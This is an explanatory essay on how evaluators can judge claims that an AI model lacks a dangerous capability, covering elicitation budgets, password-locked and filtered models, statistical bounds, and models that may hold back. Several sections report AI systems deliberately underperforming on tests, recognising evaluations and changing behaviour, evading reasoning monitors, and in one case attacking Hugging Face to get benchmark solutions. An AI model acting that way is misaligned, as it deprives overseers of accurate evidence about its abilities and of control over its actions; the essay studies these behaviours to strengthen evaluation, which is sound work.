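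Some curves may never flatten. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving over the whole range, though the gains were smaller towards the end. Past a certain point, extending a run improved the result no faster than starting new attempts would. From then on, evaluators would do better to use the remaining tokens for new attempts or a different scaffold.

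Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This should be high when the budget is too small for any success, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for describing what an attacker would do to save money, but may be too small for ruling out a capability. Suppose that 100 runs at a small budget cost $200 and 20 of them succeed, while 100 runs at a larger budget cost $1,000 and 28 succeed. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $36, which would hardly deter a hostile state, and the larger budget reveals eight successes that the smaller one would have recorded as failures.

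Evaluators often have to stop improving their test setup because of a deadline. METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, before their release, and reported that they did not exceed the best public model it had tested, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had already improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Bova and colleagues note that METR had far fewer resources for this testing than its own example protocol called for, and that METR expected the results to be underestimates.

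METR's later figures suggest that it had not missed a large jump in capability. In its June 2025 data, o1-preview had a 50% time horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest of the earlier models. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. METR was still right not to claim an upper bound in 2024, because it could not know how much better o1-preview would have performed with more work.

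### A margin for the work nobody did

Evaluators nearly always stop before they have tried everything, so they should add a margin to the measured score before comparing it with the limit in the claim. In its guidelines, METR asks them to declare that any margin they use is sufficient, but does not suggest a size. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the size, preferably from how much similar scores have risen in the past.

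Evaluators can estimate how much a model's score might improve by comparing earlier models' first scores with the best that anyone later achieved on the same tasks, within the tools and budget that the claim allows. Suppose that five earlier models gained 2, 3, 5, 6 and 14 percentage points. The new model succeeds on 11% of tasks, and the claim is that it would succeed on fewer than 20%. Adding the average gain of 6 points gives 17%, so the claim still holds. Adding the largest gain gives 25%, so the evaluators can't rule the capability out. The largest gain is the better margin when a mistake could do serious harm, but even that may be too small if elicitation improves newer models' scores more. METR suggests collecting such figures by asking a second team to try to improve on the first team's score.

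The margin also has to cover any difference between the budget in the test and the budget in the claim. By AISI's estimates, a horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens would have to be multiplied by about seven to describe a user who can use 50 million. That correction is large, and evaluators could avoid it by testing at the larger budget for perhaps $10 a run, so they should rely on a margin only for budgets they cannot afford. AISI also mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more compute, so a margin of a few points could not make up for skipping elicitation.

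Margins are hardest to set when the score is zero, because multiplying zero by seven changes nothing and adding a few points is arbitrary. Evaluators can use partial progress to judge how close the model came. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a model that regularly gets through 28 of them is probably much closer to success than one that stops at the third, although neither completes the attack. Evaluators can also check the logs for runs where the model found the right approach and then ran out of tokens. Either finding is a reason not to treat a score of zero as safely below the limit.

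### Whether anyone could ever establish an absence claim

Critics may object that requiring a fair chance makes it impossible to establish that a model lacks a capability. Whenever a model fails, someone can reply that a better prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget would have worked, and evaluators can never try them all.

The claim that a model lacks a capability is falsifiable, since a single success within the claim's limits would refute it. No test could refute the reply that the model would succeed with enough elicitation, because after any number of failures there is something left to try. Unless critics name a method or a budget, they have not yet given the evaluators a reason to change their estimate. They can make the reply testable by saying what the model needs, such as a debugger or 30 million tokens, as Glazunov and Brand did.

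The objection is stronger as a point about confirmation. No evaluation could come close to establishing that no amount of effort could ever bring out the capability. METR concedes in its guidelines that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produced large gains within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no approach that would predictably do so. Because that declaration is about what the evaluators know, readers have little reason to believe it if a developer says little about how hard its staff looked.

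The solution is to state in the claim exactly how much effort it assumes. "This model cannot complete the attack" sets no clear limit on effort. Another team could check a more specific claim, such as "A team of two security engineers, with a week to build a scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt, would get this model to complete the attack in fewer than 5% of attempts." If a larger team succeeds after a year, the specific claim was still true, but it may no longer be enough for deciding on safeguards.

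The claim should also limit how much help a prompt can give, because with enough help the people writing it would be doing the task. METR distinguishes between general and task-specific fixes. It says evaluators should supply advice that would help on every task, such as how the tools work, but it counts a failure as real if the model lacked only a hint specific to that task. Telling Gemini 1.5 Flash that the program contained a vulnerability was general advice, because every program in that test had one. If the prompt had told it which line to attack, a success would have shown only that it could follow directions from someone who had already found the flaw.

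## Telling a model that cannot from a model that did not

Even with suitable tasks, tools and budget, a model can fail for reasons other than inability. It may refuse, misread the request, give a different kind of answer than the evaluators wanted, or underperform on purpose. All of these can produce the same score as inability, so evaluators need other evidence to identify the cause.

### Failures that look like inability

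Some refusals come from software around the model. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which simulated users disclose a mental-health crisis. They ran each model three times and scored an empty reply as zero, because silence doesn't help someone in crisis. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave no final reply in 7.5% of attempts. These empty replies came back in about 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for its real answers, and the same 46 conversations ended in an empty reply in all three runs. Rein and colleagues concluded that a filter was blocking the replies, though they couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model.

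These blanks reversed a comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5. Overall, Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Fable 5 scored 69.4%. But on the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%. Like unfinished answers, the blanks are missing data when the claim is about the model's ability, but not when it is about the service.

A model that misreads a request may fail at everything that depends on understanding it. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest scorer, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, so it may have failed to suggest help because it did not notice that anyone needed it. But in Rein and colleagues' data, Maverick also missed at least one recommended source of help or safety step in 69.6% of the 322 conversations where it did recognise the crisis, so misreading explains only part of its failures.

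Models can also leave out something they are able to produce because nobody asked for it. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of practical advice from three models and looked for problems solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. He found none. When he asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. The study is small, Shigemura classified all the outputs himself, and listing miracles is easier than building a story around one. Still, the 300 outputs do not show that the models were unable to describe a miracle, because the prompts gave them no particular reason to describe one.

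Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, is harder to detect than the other three because the model may adjust whatever the evaluators look at.

### Models with a capability hidden inside them

Evaluators rarely know what an ordinary model can do, so they can't tell how often their elicitation method misses something. They can find out by testing the method on known-answer models. To make one, researchers take a model that has some capability and train it to hide that capability. They then run the elicitation method as if they didn't know about the hiding. The method's recovery rate is the share of these models in which it finds the capability.

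Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. In the programming version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model performed at its full ability with the password and imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model without it. Other versions hid skill at mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining why code was wrong. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training on a set of examples).

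On tasks that called for long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models given demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Evaluators of a frontier model may have no better source of demonstrations than a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic elicited dangerous capabilities from Claude 3 with demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens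 any conclusions drawn from the results.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. This recovered most of the programming skill. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a partner so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore poorly suited to drawing out a capability that never shows, which is when evaluators most need a reliable method.

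*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. It adds a second kind of known-answer model, made by circuit-breaking, which is training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access. An evaluator who had checked prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have been wrong to rely on it for programming.

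### From a recovery rate to the sensitivity of a test

A recovery rate estimates sensitivity, the probability s that a capable model passes, if evaluators count a model as recovered only when it reaches the pass mark in their claim. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of tasks without its password, 60% with it, and 45% after elicitation. The method has recovered 70% of the hidden performance, but that figure is not its sensitivity. The method detects this model's capability if the pass mark is 40% but misses it if the mark is 50%. The estimate of s is the share of models known to have the capability that reach the mark after elicitation.

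Suppose the method succeeds with 18 models out of 20. The estimate of s is then 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.97. With a false-pass rate f of 0.02, a failure would lower the probability that a new model has the capability from 50% to about 9%, with a range of 3% to 23% across the interval. The interval assumes that the 20 results are independent. If the researchers hid the capability in the same way every time, the results are mostly evidence about that way of hiding it.

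Evaluators should also run the method on models that lack the capability, because fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. If 90% of capable models pass after the training (s = 0.9) and 2% of incapable models do, a pass multiplies the odds that the model already had the capability by 45. If 30% of incapable models pass, it multiplies the odds by only three.

### Whether natural capabilities are as easy to find

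Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a recovery rate measured on planted capabilities may be too high for natural ones. A natural failure to show a capability may depend on context in more complicated ways than a password lock, which is a simple rule. They had also trained their strong models specifically for the tasks, which probably made the skill easier to recover. And their weak answers imitated the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point that an ordinary model might not provide.

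The lock may also have been shallow, because the researchers added it to a finished model by fine-tuning. They tested this with very small models on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. All of them eventually unlocked, though, and the number of demonstrations needed was still small.

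A planted capability could also be harder to find than one in an ordinary model. Researchers train known-answer models to hide the capability, while many ordinary models fail only because of a poor prompt and would succeed with a better one. Circuit-breaking made the hidden capability even harder to recover, so the recovery rate depends heavily on how hard the researchers tried to defeat the recovery method.

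A failed test is weaker evidence if the method recovers natural capabilities less often than planted ones. If a method recovers 95% of planted capabilities and does equally well on natural ones, a failure lowers a 50% probability that the model has the capability to about 5%. If it recovers only 60% of natural ones, the same failure lowers the probability to about 29%. Nobody knows the recovery rate for natural capabilities, so evaluators would do best to hide capabilities in several ways and use the lowest recovery rate among the ways that resemble their own case. Password-locked models also provide no evidence about capabilities that need new tools or a better scaffold, because the password alone was enough to bring out the hidden skill.

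### Recognising a good reply and writing one

Testing a method on known-answer models shows how well it works in general. Rein and colleagues tried to find out why particular models failed particular criteria. In *DistressBench*, clinicians wrote each user's messages and revised a weighted checklist for grading the models' replies, with items such as naming a suitable crisis service. A model's score is the share of the checklist's total weight that it earns. The median score was 71.4% and the highest was 88.4%.

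For each failed criterion in a sample, the researchers paired the model's own reply with a clinician's reply that met the criterion. They asked the model which reply was better, without revealing who had written either. Then they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. They did this with 22 of the models, on 3,922 failed criteria.

Only 4.1% of the lost weight came from cases where the model could not pick out the right reply even when shown the criterion. For 85.0% of it, the model picked correctly when shown the criterion but had not considered that reply the better message. For criteria about getting the user to help, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly endorsed the omission. Judging by the models' answers, most of the lost weight came from a disagreement about what a good reply contains.

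The 4.1% may be somewhat low, because a model that guessed between two replies would be right about half the time. The 85.0% is probably too high, since part of the disagreement was about style. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that also met the criterion, models preferred the alternative to their own reply in 34.0% of cases, up from 10.4%. Length also had some influence, but models still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two were of similar length.

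Picking the better of two replies is also much easier than writing it. In 300 conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and explained what its own lacked, the researchers gave it that explanation and asked for a new reply. The new replies met the failed criteria only 53.2% of the time. The remaining failures don't necessarily show inability, because the models had one attempt and only their own explanation to work from. To test ability more directly, evaluators could give a model the criterion itself, ask for a reply that meets it, and repeat the request several times.

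One model's success on a test is limited evidence that a model that failed it has the capability. Of the 25 models, 22 met between 5.4% and 10.9% of the criteria that called for a safety disclaimer, while another met 84.6%. At least one current model can therefore do the task, but each of the 22 could still be unable to do it, or its developer could have trained it to leave disclaimers out.

### Fine-tuning as a test of absence

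If a few demonstrations sharply raise a model's score, the capability was probably there already, because one worked solution can't teach a model to program. If long training hardly moves the score, the capability was more likely absent. Evaluators who use fine-tuning this way have to determine whether it recovered an existing capability or taught a new one, and it helps to have models that certainly never learned the subject for comparison.

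O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made such models by removing documents related to hazardous biology from their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on ordinary text. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They measured what the models knew with published questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options, and the filtered models then scored at about the level of chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general abilities.

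The comparison with circuit-breaking is the most useful for telling recovery from learning. The researchers used circuit-breaking to suppress the same knowledge in a model that had seen the unfiltered text. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The circuit-broken model's score quickly rose again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. WikiText could hardly have taught the biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had it all along.

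The researchers also trained the models on the subject itself, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training far better than the circuit-broken ones. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Evaluators can build on this with three checks.

| Check | Result that suggests recovery | Result that suggests fresh learning or absence |
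|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on unrelated text | The score rises | The score stays where it was |
| Fine-tune on a few demonstrations, then test other parts of the task family | The score rises on those parts too | The score rises only on tasks close to the demonstrations |
| Give the same training to a model known to lack the capability | The tested model improves much faster | The two improve at the same rate |

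As a hypothetical example of the last check, suppose both models start at 10%, and 50 demonstrations raise the tested model to 48% and the comparison model to 13%. About 3 points of the tested model's gain seem to come from learning during training, and the other 35 probably come from recovering a skill it already had. If both models reach 48% only after 50,000 demonstrations, the tested model probably learned the skill from them. The comparison is fair only if the two models are otherwise similar, since a stronger model may learn faster.

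Training can also fail to recover a capability that a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues' models had a hidden mathematical skill, but reinforcement learning often failed to elicit it. The researchers also mention that a developer who wanted to deceive auditors might build a model to resist fine-tuning. Evaluators should therefore confirm that the same training recovers the capability from a model known to have it before they count failed training as evidence of absence.

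A model can also lack knowledge but still perform the task when given the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. So even if a model lacks the knowledge, users might still get the capability by giving it a search tool. The researchers note, however, that the model may add little for someone who can already find the information by searching.

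### Models that may recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently during the test. Anthropic discusses this in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it admits that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

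Anthropic describes sandbagging on capability tests as a possibility. A person could instruct a model to lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the model could do so unprompted. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, presumably in a test that calls for deception, or it might try to look weak to improve its chances of release or lighter monitoring. The company is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on records of real internal use. It also intends to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after release.

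OpenAI disclosed that its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari reports that the models became focused on solving ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and tried to get its solutions. OpenAI does not conclude that they recognised it as a test. If they did, they were trying to score higher, which would make them look more capable than they were. So a model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back, and evaluators have to consider that its score may be too high as well as too low.

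### The cooperation assumption

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about how much evaluators can learn from behaviour alone. Mahran describes a model by the differences it can detect. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, so if no single answer is right for both, it will get at least one wrong. Being able to tell the inputs apart is therefore necessary for the task, though not sufficient.

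His worked example has 20 mathematical solutions, each with sound or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who sees only the final answers asks each model to return a solution that looks the same to the judge. One model misreads 8 as 3, so it fails on one of those numbers, and the judge can see the failure. A second model can tell sound reasoning from flawed, but always replies with sound reasoning and the matching final answer. A third can't tell them apart but gives exactly the same replies, so the judge can't distinguish it from the second.

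A sharper judge that also examined the reasoning would not settle whether a model can detect flaws. A model that can detect them could keep replying as if it could not, and would then fail in the same places as a model that really can't. Mahran proves more generally that a model able to detect every difference a weaker model can is also able to match the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and that no behavioural test can separate the two when it does. Behaviour can therefore show that a model has an ability, but it can show that the model lacks one only if the model cooperates.

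Suppose a model with the capability cooperates with probability c and otherwise imitates an incapable model perfectly. The likelihood ratio of a failure then can't fall below 1 − c, however good the elicitation is. The table uses a 50% prior probability that the model has the capability and sets f to 0.02.

| Probability of cooperation | After a failure, if the test finds 95% of cooperating capable models | After a failure, if it finds all of them |
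|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 95% | 9% | 5% |
| 80% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who wants to get below 5% from this starting point therefore has to be about 95% sure that a capable model would cooperate, even with a perfect test. Goemans and colleagues' safety-case template already includes the claim that the model did not underperform on purpose. By Mahran's argument, a safety case that relies only on behaviour needs this claim.

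The theorem is about what is possible, and Mahran accepts that a model might be unwilling or unable to imitate a weaker one. Exact imitation would require knowing how the weaker model behaves on every input and being able to compute the same answers, which many models probably can't do. An imperfect imitation might be detectable, but detecting it would only show that the model differs from the one it was copying, and an honest model with unusual weaknesses could differ in the same way. What the model says about its abilities doesn't help either. A test can expose a false claim to an ability, but a model that falsely denies having one can fail the test on purpose.

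Evidence that a model is cooperating therefore has to come from a source the model doesn't control, or from changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can reveal a capability that no test of the unchanged model would. Another method adds random noise to the model's weights. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025) in which models working at their true level got worse as the noise increased, while models that were holding back often got better, apparently because the noise disrupted the holding back before it affected their ability. When the researchers instructed models to underperform, noise raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. They warned that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks, where noise could destroy the ability as well.

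Evaluators can compare a model's answers with records it cannot write to, such as system logs, and with readings of its internal activity, although a probe that finds no sign of an ability may just be too coarse to detect it. A model's written reasoning is less independent evidence, because the model writes that too. In experiments by Li and colleagues (2025), a monitor read the reasoning of models that had successfully underperformed when told to. It missed 2% to 6% of them when they didn't know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they did. Knowledge of the training data can directly support the conclusion that a model lacks an ability. For example, we can believe that O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, never learned the biology without assuming that they were cooperating.

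How much such evidence helps depends on how reliably it exposes a model that is holding back. In the table's row with an 80% probability of cooperation, a failure on the less than perfect test leaves a 19% probability that the model has the capability. If a noise test that would expose 90% of the models that hold back, and would never give a false alarm, shows no sign of holding back, that probability drops to about 6%. If the task is so hard that the noise test would expose only 30% of them, the same result lowers it to about 15%.

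## How many failures are enough

Evaluators usually run many tasks, often several times each, and report a count such as 0 successes in 50 attempts. Even if the tasks were suitable and the model cooperated, it could still have a small chance of success on each attempt and fail all 50 by luck. The highest success rate that could plausibly produce such a result depends on the number of failures and on whether the attempts were independent.

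### What zero successes leave possible

Suppose that a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and that no attempt affects another. It then fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Evaluators can look for the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance, by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, evaluators can reject any success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce n failures less than 5% of the time. When n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong,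 Is Everything All Right?"

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten failures in a row do not establish that a model lacks a capability, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten independent attempts in about 6% of tests. After ten such failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 26%. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses, not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the evaluators knew beforehand.

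The usual textbook error bar is badly misleading when a model fails every attempt, because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed success rate. After ten failures and no successes, the error bar has zero width, as if ten failures had proved that the model never succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against error bars of this kind for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

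### Ten attempts at one cyberattack

Testers can easily miss a capability if they give a model only a few attempts. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30%, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time, while ten would all fail only 3% of the time.

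The 30% is uncertain because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 7%, all ten attempts would fail about half the time, so AISI may have been a little lucky to see a success.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results as 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 3 in 10 at a second simulation, Cooling Tower. The improvement from 3 to 6 at The Last Ones may be real, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more about 26% of the time. According to The Decoder, no model had passed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier Mythos. If the earlier version had failed it ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, close to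 the 30% the newer version scored.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts in the April test. Three attempts completed all 32, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Even if no attempt had succeeded, that partial progress would have been a reason for caution about concluding that the model lacked the capability.

### Runs that repeat each other

Ten attempts at one simulation are evidence about that simulation, but a claim about a whole task family requires several tasks, and evaluators often run each one repeatedly. If they run ten tasks ten times each and see no success, putting n = 100 into the formula gives an upper bound of 3%. That bound is too low if the model either always solves a given task or never does. In that case, the last nine runs of each task add no information, so the evaluators have only ten trials and the bound is 26%.

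Most cases are in between. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they all give the same result. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, is more accurate than this rough shortcut. The table shows the results of both methods for 100 failures on ten tasks.

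| Correlation between runs of a task | Effective number of trials | Upper bound by the shortcut | Upper bound by the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.21 | 34 | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.48 | 19 | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.67 | 14 | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The middle rows come from real agents. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business databases and counted the runs that did irreversible damage. For a pool of five of these models, the correlation was 0.21. Khurdi also cites 0.48 from another benchmark, ClawsBench, but for scores rather than damage. The 0.67 is a rough figure for GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, and assumes that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks with mixed results. If that pattern is typical of capability tests, independence is a poor assumption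 for repeated runs.

Evaluators can test whether repeated runs of a task are independent, but not on the tasks they most care about. If every run failed, the results don't vary, so evaluators can't use them to estimate the correlation between runs. They have to estimate it from easier tasks or from other models. For example, if a model succeeds on 30% of runs over a set of easier tasks and its runs are independent, it should fail all ten runs on only about 3% of those tasks. If it fails all ten on half of them, runs of the same task are strongly correlated. When evaluators have no such data, the safe course is to count each task once, however many times they ran it.

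Repeating a task is still useful, because some models succeed only occasionally. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 broke an approval rule in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would have missed it 84% of the time. If the total number of runs is fixed, using more tasks gives a better bound on the average success rate, while running each task more times is better for finding rare behaviour.

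Evaluators also have to make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, even though responses are what users receive. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with a different operator or random seed.

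### A user who tries a thousand times

An upper bound on a model's success rate per attempt may not be reassuring if users can make many attempts. A model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts has a 74% chance of scoring 0 out of 100 on a test. But a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 95% chance of succeeding.

Evaluators can work backwards from the user. Suppose they want 95% confidence that a user with k attempts has at most a probability q of succeeding. The number of attempts they need, all of them failures, is

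n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

To keep a user's chance of success below 50%, evaluators need about 4.3 times as many failures as the user makes attempts. They need about 13 times as many to keep it below 20%, and about 58 times as many to keep it below 5%. For a user with 1,000 attempts, the 5% limit would require about 58,000 failures. At $10 a run, roughly the average cost of AISI's long cybersecurity runs, the total would be about $580,000. Most evaluators would do better to limit the claim to fewer attempts or look for partial progress.

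The user's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 0.3% comes from a model that always solves 3 tasks in every 1,000 and never solves the others. Someone who needs a particular task among the other 997 gains nothing from retrying, but an attacker who will accept any of 1,000 targets can try them all and succeed on three. Correlated runs make the evaluators' failures weaker evidence about the average rate, but they may also make retrying less useful, depending on how much choice the user has.

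### When a clean record is strong evidence

An upper bound tells evaluators which success rates to reject, but not how much to change their minds. Kaur addresses this with likelihood ratios. Her paper is about harmful outputs, and asks how far a test without any should shift belief from a high rate of harm to one half as large. To apply this to capabilities, let a success take the place of a harmful output and an independent attempt at a task take the place of a prompt. The high rate, p, is then the lowest success rate that would matter. The likelihood ratio after n failures is

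((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

This applies the earlier rule for one failure n times, with s = p and f = p/2. At a rate of 1%, each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.995, so evaluators need 138 failures to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten. The last column of the table gives the effect of 520 failures, which is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited adversarial set.

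| Higher success rate | Failures needed to halve the odds | Failures needed to divide the odds by ten | Probability of the higher rate after 520 failures, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 49% |

The same clean record is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. Kaur therefore argues that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether and that developers are wrong to cite them as evidence against rare catastrophes. Even a clean record on 100,000 independent prompts could not halve the odds of a harm rate below about 0.0014%.

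The number of failures needed depends on which alternative the 1% success rate is compared with. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time doesn't lack the capability in the ordinary sense, so an evaluator may prefer to compare the 1% rate with a rate of zero. The likelihood ratio after n failures is then 0.99^n, so 69 failures are enough to halve the odds that the model has the 1% rate rather than a rate of zero, and 230 are enough to divide them by ten.

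Kaur calculates that, at a 1% rate, a clean record on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This result is easy to misread because, as Kaur acknowledges, a single harmful output in 520 prompts also favours a rate below 1%. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five. Similarly, in a capability test, one success in 520 attempts is evidence that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, but it also shows that the model can succeed.

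For rare events, Kaur recommends a more discriminating procedure rather than a larger set of prompts. In her example, an expert team draws out the behaviour from 90% of models in the high-risk group and 10% of models in the other group. One failed campaign by this team divides the odds by nine. At a 0.1% rate, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. The team's 90% figure has to come from tests on a model known to have the capability, like the known-answer models described earlier. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them.

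These figures assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain families of prompts written from a single template. If 458 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 135 independent trials. A result that seemed to divide the odds by ten would then divide them by slightly less than two.

### Testing for absence directly

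Most statistical tests start by assuming that there is no effect. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start by assuming that the model succeeds at or above some threshold rate. Their one-sided test concludes that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't meet it just by running a small test.

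The test allows some attempts to succeed. The table gives the number of attempts needed to reject a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, and the chance that a model with a true success rate of 1% would pass.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

With 59 attempts, evaluators would fail to establish a true claim that a model's success rate is below the threshold almost half the time, because a model well below it can still succeed once by luck. The power of a test is the chance that it establishes a true claim. With 20 attempts the power is zero, since even 20 failures don't rule out success rates of up to 14%.

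Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered, meaning that they included too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied the results. The models may still have lacked the capabilities. Whether an evaluation had enough trials also depends on the threshold that its policy claim implies, and a developer could reply that it meant a weaker one. Stating the threshold in advance would prevent that dispute.

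Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which lets evaluators check the results after every attempt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test this way would raise its error rate, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks by setting its stopping rule in advance.

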